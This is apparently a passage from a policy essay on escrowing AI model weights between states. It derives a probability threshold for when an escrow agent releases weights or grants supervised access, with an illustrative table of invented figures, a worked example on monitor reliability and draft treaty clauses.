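The threshold depends only on the ratio of the two harms. If they are equal, the threshold is one half, the ordinary standard in civil courts. If a wrong release is 19 times worse, the threshold is 95 per cent. The figures in this table are invented, on a scale where the loss of one month's service is 10.

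| What the beneficiary would receive | *W* | *D* | Release when *p* exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full weights, after a month without service | 190 | 10 | 95% |
| Supervised access, after a month without service | 2.5 | 10 | 20% |
| Full weights, while supervised access is working | 190 | 2 | 99% |
| Full weights, after six months without any service | 190 | 60 | 76% |
| Full weights of an ageing model, after six months without any service | 60 | 60 | 50% |

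*W* is large for full weights because nobody can undo their release. A 95 per cent threshold rules out most vague commercial conditions, because reasonable judges may never be 95 per cent sure that a breach was "material". Conditions based on measurements can meet the threshold, but they may need more than one monitor.

Suppose the agent expects only one claim in ten to be genuine. Its monitor detects 99 per cent of real losses and falsely reports a loss in 1 per cent of other cases. Out of 1,000 claims, the monitor would confirm 99 genuine ones and 9 false ones, so the probability that a confirmed claim is genuine is 99/108, or about 92 per cent, which is below the threshold. If a second monitor with the same error rates agrees, the probability rises to 99.9 per cent, but only if the two monitors are independent. Two that use the beneficiary's own network will both report a loss when that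 network fails.

> The Agent shall treat the Service as lost only if at least two monitors, on separate networks outside the territory of both States, record the loss. If the Depositor State blocks a monitor, that monitor counts as recording a loss.

Under supervised access, the agent runs the deposited model at a site it controls and the beneficiary sends requests over the internet. The beneficiary never holds the files, and the agent can end the access if the claim proves false, so *W* is much smaller. Nearly all of the benefit remains, because the beneficiary lost a service and this access restores it. If the agent needs only 20 per cent confidence in the claim, it should act on a plausible claim and hear objections afterwards, as in a commercial demand release. If it needs 95 per cent, it should wait for objections first, as in the contrary instructions procedure. Vendors and customers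 usually settle the choice between these procedures by bargaining power, but it can instead depend on what the agent is releasing.

*W* is small only while the supervision holds. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes a technical version in which the weights stay encrypted and only named chips can decrypt them. It warns that someone with physical possession of the chips could probably extract the key unless the makers had substantially hardened them. If the chips are in the beneficiary's own data centre, *W* therefore rises back towards the figure for full weights. In another version, an internationally monitored centre performs a small but essential part of every calculation, so switching it off stops the model everywhere else. That keeps access reversible, but the centre has to stay open and connected.

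Supervised access can also be dangerous without theft. If the depositor had withdrawn the model because users were bypassing its safeguards, the agent's copy would have the same flaw. With *W* at 30 instead of 2.5, the threshold is 75 per cent, so the agent should no longer act on a plausible claim alone.

The two thresholds suggest two stages, with separate periods in place of the single 14 days used earlier:

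> When the Service has been lost for 3 consecutive days, the Agent shall provide Supervised Access within 24 hours of a claim, and the Depositor State may dispute the claim afterwards. When both the Service and Supervised Access have been lost for 45 consecutive days, the Agent shall deliver the Deposit, unless the Depositor State shows from the monitors' records within 10 days that either was available.

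A customer with this clause could have claimed on 16 June 2026 and resumed work the next day, without any release of the weights, provided the agent was not subject to the American order and the depositor had not used its 30-day pause.

The table also suggests that the threshold for releasing full weights should fall over time, as the beneficiary's losses mount and the model ages. The parties could provide for this by requiring less proof after six months. They should not assume that *D* keeps rising, though, because a country that has managed without a model for half a year has usually found an alternative.

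The formula leaves out any harm that follows a *correct* release. If thieves could take the weights from the beneficiary's data centre, that danger is the same whether or not the claim was genuine. Call this harm *L*, and let *W* be only the additional harm of a mistaken release. The agent should then release when *L* + (1 − *p*)*W* < *pD*, which gives

*p* > (*W* + *L*) / (*W* + *D*)

With *W* at 190, *D* at 10 and *L* at 5, the threshold rises from 95 to 97.5 per cent. When *L* is as large as *D*, no evidence is strong enough, and the agent should refuse even a claim that it knows to be true. The states can estimate *L* before they sign, and if it is too high they should agree only to supervised access, because the agent ought to break a promise to release the weights. By the same calculation, the clause above withholds the weights while supervised access is working, because *D* is then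 only 2 and a modest risk of theft outweighs it.

The formula also treats the parties' behaviour as fixed, and it isn't. A low threshold tempts a beneficiary to exaggerate an outage, while a high one lets a depositor cut the service and dispute the records. The two states will not agree on the harms either, since most of *D* falls on the beneficiary and most of *W* on the depositor and on third countries that have no seat at the table. A depositor might put the harms at 190 and 5 and ask for 97 per cent, and a beneficiary at 30 and 60 and ask for 33. They do not need to settle whose estimates are right. They need one number for each remedy, agreed before either of them knows when a claim will come:

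> The Agent shall provide Supervised Access if it considers the claim at least 20 per cent likely to be true, and shall deliver the Deposit only if it considers the claim at least 95 per cent likely to be true.
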